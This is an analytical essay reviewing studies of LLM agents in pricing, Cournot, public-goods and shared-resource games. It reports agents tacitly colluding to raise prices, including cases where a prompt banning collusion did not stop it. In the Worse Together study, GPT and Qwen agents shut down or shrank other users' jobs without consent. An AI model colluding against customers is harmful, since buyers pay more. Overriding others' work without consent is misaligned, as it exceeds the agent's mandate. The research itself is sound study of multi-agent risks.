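Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents based on Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where players choose quantities instead of prices. The two agents' payoffs were the same as those of two sellers with no costs in a market where the price is 15 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5, the price is 5, and each earns 25. If both produce only 3.75, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns about 28. Customers then get 25% less and pay 50% more per unit.

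The agents started at the equilibrium, but one cut its quantity to 4 in round two, the other soon followed, and by round five both had settled on 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, the agent retaliated by raising its own to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent lowered its quantity.

The researchers also had agents bid for network capacity, which they received in proportion to their bids. In the two-player version, each player bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. The extra money comes entirely from whoever collects the bids, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents moved towards low bids. Yao and colleagues call the result socially optimal, but their total includes only the bidders' earnings.

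Yao and colleagues think that fairness explains the cooperation, because the agents considered the other side's payoff in their written reasoning. But the prompt they print for the network game told agents that everyone would gain from lower bids, suggested a low bid as a signal, and recommended punishing anyone who took advantage of it. Agents told to consider only the current round played the Nash equilibrium. Concern for the other player also faded near the end of the Cournot game, and in the last round an agent played its best response, which is roughly what a selfish player facing tit for tat would do.

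In the best-known pricing experiment, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The Nash price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Prices settled above the Nash level under both prompts tested, and were higher under the prompt that stressed only profit than under the one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more.

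When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profit prompt, the average price was 1.79. They also found one cause of the high prices in the original GPT-4 runs. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices.

High prices don't show that the agents had failed to learn game theory. The Nash price is the equilibrium of a single round, and these firms expected to meet again. At the monopoly price each firm earns 33.75 a round, and at the Nash price 22.29. By our calculation, a firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 41.2 for one round. If both firms use grim trigger, the monopoly price is sustainable when the chance of another round is at least

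(41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

So two copies of homo economicus could also charge the monopoly price, and an agent that has learned the theory of repeated games well might collude better than one that has learned only to undercut.

Fish and colleagues suggest that models might learn to collude from public documents about collusion, including antitrust cases and papers like their own. They have no evidence for this, and they note that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents. If models do learn this way, prosecuting cartels could make collusion by AI agents more common, which would be a case of Barnesian performativity.

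### How trained preferences affect prices

Lu and colleagues put their versions of GPT-4o into the same two-firm market, using prompts adapted from Fish and colleagues. They call the profit prompt "collusive" and the undercutting prompt "competitive". The table shows average prices when both firms used the same version.

| | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
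| Trained on homo economicus | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Trained on homo moralis | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| *Nash price* | *1.47* | *1.47* |
| *Monopoly price* | *1.93* | *1.93* |

Ordinary GPT-4o charged buyers the most under both prompts. Under the competitive prompt, the version trained on homo economicus priced almost exactly at the Nash level, and the version trained on homo moralis priced below it. The prompt mattered more than the training, since each version's price changed by at least 0.20 between prompts. Each result comes from only three runs.

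The moral version's low prices are puzzling because the formula used to train it implies higher ones. Lu and colleagues nevertheless see the low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences. Homo moralis considers what it would earn if the other player did the same, and two sellers who both charge more earn more, up to the monopoly price. With the training weight of 0.5, and counting only the sellers' profits, it should charge about 1.71 in a single round. The model may have learned a looser idea of decency that extends to customers, or the result may be chance.

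A model's cooperation rate in standard games also poorly predicts the prices it sets. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-firm markets for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies at their lowest reasoning settings. The profit index below is 0% at the Nash level and 100% at the monopoly level. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Profit index | Average price |
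|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but when it set prices, its customers paid the most. In 14 of 20 runs, its prices drifted far above even the monopoly level, and the firms lost so many sales that they earned little. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only rules about staying close to the other firms' prices. These prices hurt both buyers and sellers, and they came from neither collusion nor equilibrium play.

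### Evidence from real markets

Researchers know almost nothing about whether deployed AI agents collude. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. But Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

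The closest evidence concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues also cite work showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though a firm can raise its markup without collusion by pricing more skilfully. Anthropic's office market involved real goods and money, but it lasted a week and every agent was a copy of Claude. The rest of the evidence in this section comes from simulations.

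### Sharing a cost or a resource

When a group has to share a cost, both selfish play and habitual contributions can be disastrous. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to build up a common pool. Each agent could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with known probability *p*.

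If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only if *p* is above 1/2. When *p* is lower, homo economicus gives nothing, and the group does better than it would by reaching the target. When *p* is above 1/2, the group reaches exactly 120 in some equilibria, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing.

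The table shows average contributions when six copies of one model played together. In the last three columns, the prompt used more neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final cash mattered.

| | No risk | No risk, own cash | 10% risk, own cash | 90% risk, own cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
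| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Selfish equilibrium* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *0 or 20* |

Four of the five models paid to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen, which helped nobody, so neither generosity nor fear of risk can explain it. Even when told to care only about their own cash, Claude and Gemini gave 20 units at a 10% risk, although members of a group that gave nothing would have kept 36 each on average. A very cautious player might accept that, but Huynh and colleagues also asked about the payoffs directly. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when told to care about its own cash, came close to textbook play.

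Groups can also fail when agents are neither selfish nor overgenerous. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for AI use too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

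Many of these agents did nothing, whereas homo economicus would have taken the budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents did interfere with one another, shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did so. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because some agent had at least begun to set priorities.

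In another test, agents arranged a group order or a trip, and one user had a special request. Someone sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Making the agents more generous would not have solved this problem.

More capable agents may not solve this problem either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that each decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. Greater sophistication can help or harm them, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

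### When cooperators meet defectors

One free-rider can steadily reduce contributions in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose three conditional cooperators and one free-rider play the public goods game with 20 tokens each. The cooperators give everything in round one, then each gives the average of the other three players' contributions in the previous round. In round two, each cooperator has seen contributions of 20, 20 and 0, so each gives 13.3. They give 8.9 in round three and only 2.6 by round six. Most models in Affonso's study were conditional cooperators, so a few defectors could have a large effect on a mixed population.

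Less flexible cooperators can fail more suddenly. In the self-play games of Huynh and colleagues, Qwen typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Suppose five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18, leaving the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the five expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. All six would have kept 20 if the sixth had given 2 more.

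The player who caused the failure still earned more than the rest of its group, which matters if people copy whichever agent earns most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this imitation using the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, imitation favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under imitation, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30, where each model's score was its average payoff over many randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

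Generous agents have the opposite problem. Grok reached the target by giving more than it needed to, and most other models gave less when playing with it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when its five partners were all Grok. Every other model earned more than Grok when grouped with it.

A seller that defects can benefit buyers. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% above the competitive price. When the researchers told one of them to care only about the short term, the markup fell to 10%. With three patient agents, the markup rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

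*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, by Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), gives an even clearer example of textbook play protecting buyers. Language models, mainly GPT-4, held back production, which in some cases raised the price to at least double the Nash level. When the researchers made the few largest firms play a best response to the market, prices returned to the Nash level, even though language models still ran the other firms.

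But mixing models doesn't reliably break up collusion. In Lee's markets, Gemini opened at the highest price and tended to keep prices high for everyone. Its competitors charged slightly less and sold more, so Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. Once prices had settled, it lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time.

### Communication

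Letting agents talk works best when they already want the same outcome. In a stag hunt, for example, a message only has to change what the players expect each other to do. Madmoun and Lahlou had four different models from 2024 play this game. None of them hunted stag without communication, but when each could first send a single word, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time.

In a public goods game, trusting the other players doesn't by itself make contributing profitable. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested one-word messages in their ten-round game with punishment, using two different multipliers for the common pot.

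| | Contributions, no messages | Contributions, with messages | Payoff, no messages | Payoff, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| Multiplier 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, agents contributed more with messages than without, but ended up with less. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tokens each player received, the contributions with messages should have produced a payoff of about 285 tokens per player. Punishment must then have destroyed almost 160 tokens per player, compared with about 73 without messages.

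With a multiplier of 4.0 and four players, a contributor gets back exactly what they put in. The game is therefore no longer a social dilemma, and it is not surprising that talking helped. The payoff of 480 is harder to explain, since full contributions over ten rounds should have earned 800 without punishment.

The newer models in *Worse Together* also had mixed results with messages. Messages helped Opus 5 agents share the research budget, raising their score from 7% to 30%. But when agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81% of the time with only shared notes and a calendar.

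A regulator would not want to let sellers communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate used that ability to collude.

### Mediators and binding agreements

A binding agreement can make even homo economicus cooperate by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma agree to a fine of 3 points for defecting. Defecting then earns 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating still earns 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is now the dominant strategy.

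A mediator can achieve the same thing without fines. Each player may let the mediator choose for them. It cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. If the other player uses the mediator, using it too earns 3, while refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses, using the mediator is the same as defecting, which is the best choice anyway. A selfish player therefore never does worse by using it. Fines and mediation both depend on an enforcer whom both sides trust.

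Paliskara and colleagues tested a looser version by adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every kind of lead they tried improved how the Claude teams shared the research budget, including leads that could only give advice. But for group orders, letting only a lead place the order helped about as little as rerunning the test. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. In reruns of failed cases, the Opus 5 teams honoured the special request 73% of the time with the block and 46% without it.

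A mediator that sets prices for competing firms is running a cartel. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, focused on data sharing between competitors. Their own experiments offer some support for that approach, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one of two agents had less access to market data.

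Rules against collusion probably need outside enforcement as well. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

### Training agents to cooperate

Developers could also train agents to cooperate, as in the experiments with moral rewards. The main objection is that an agent that cooperates unconditionally can be exploited, and so may serve its user badly. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who always defects, such an agent earns nothing and its partner earns 50. Grok's results in the collective-risk game show a milder form of this problem. Users who noticed would have good reason to switch to a tougher agent, which would leave fewer cooperators for everyone else.

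This objection is much weaker for agents trained to reciprocate. Against the same defector, tit for tat loses only the first round and earns 9 points, one fewer than defecting throughout. Against another reciprocator it earns 30. But in a larger group, withholding a contribution punishes everybody and not just the free-rider, so a free-rider can gradually drag down reciprocators' contributions. Reciprocators do better if they can single out the free-rider or leave the group.

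Reciprocity doesn't help an agent decide *whom* to cooperate with. When a company's pricing agent matches its competitors' high prices, it benefits both its owner and its rivals, but customers pay more. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude agents mentioned cooperation or coordination in their notes in about half of all rounds, and these two models' markets also came closest to monopoly profits.
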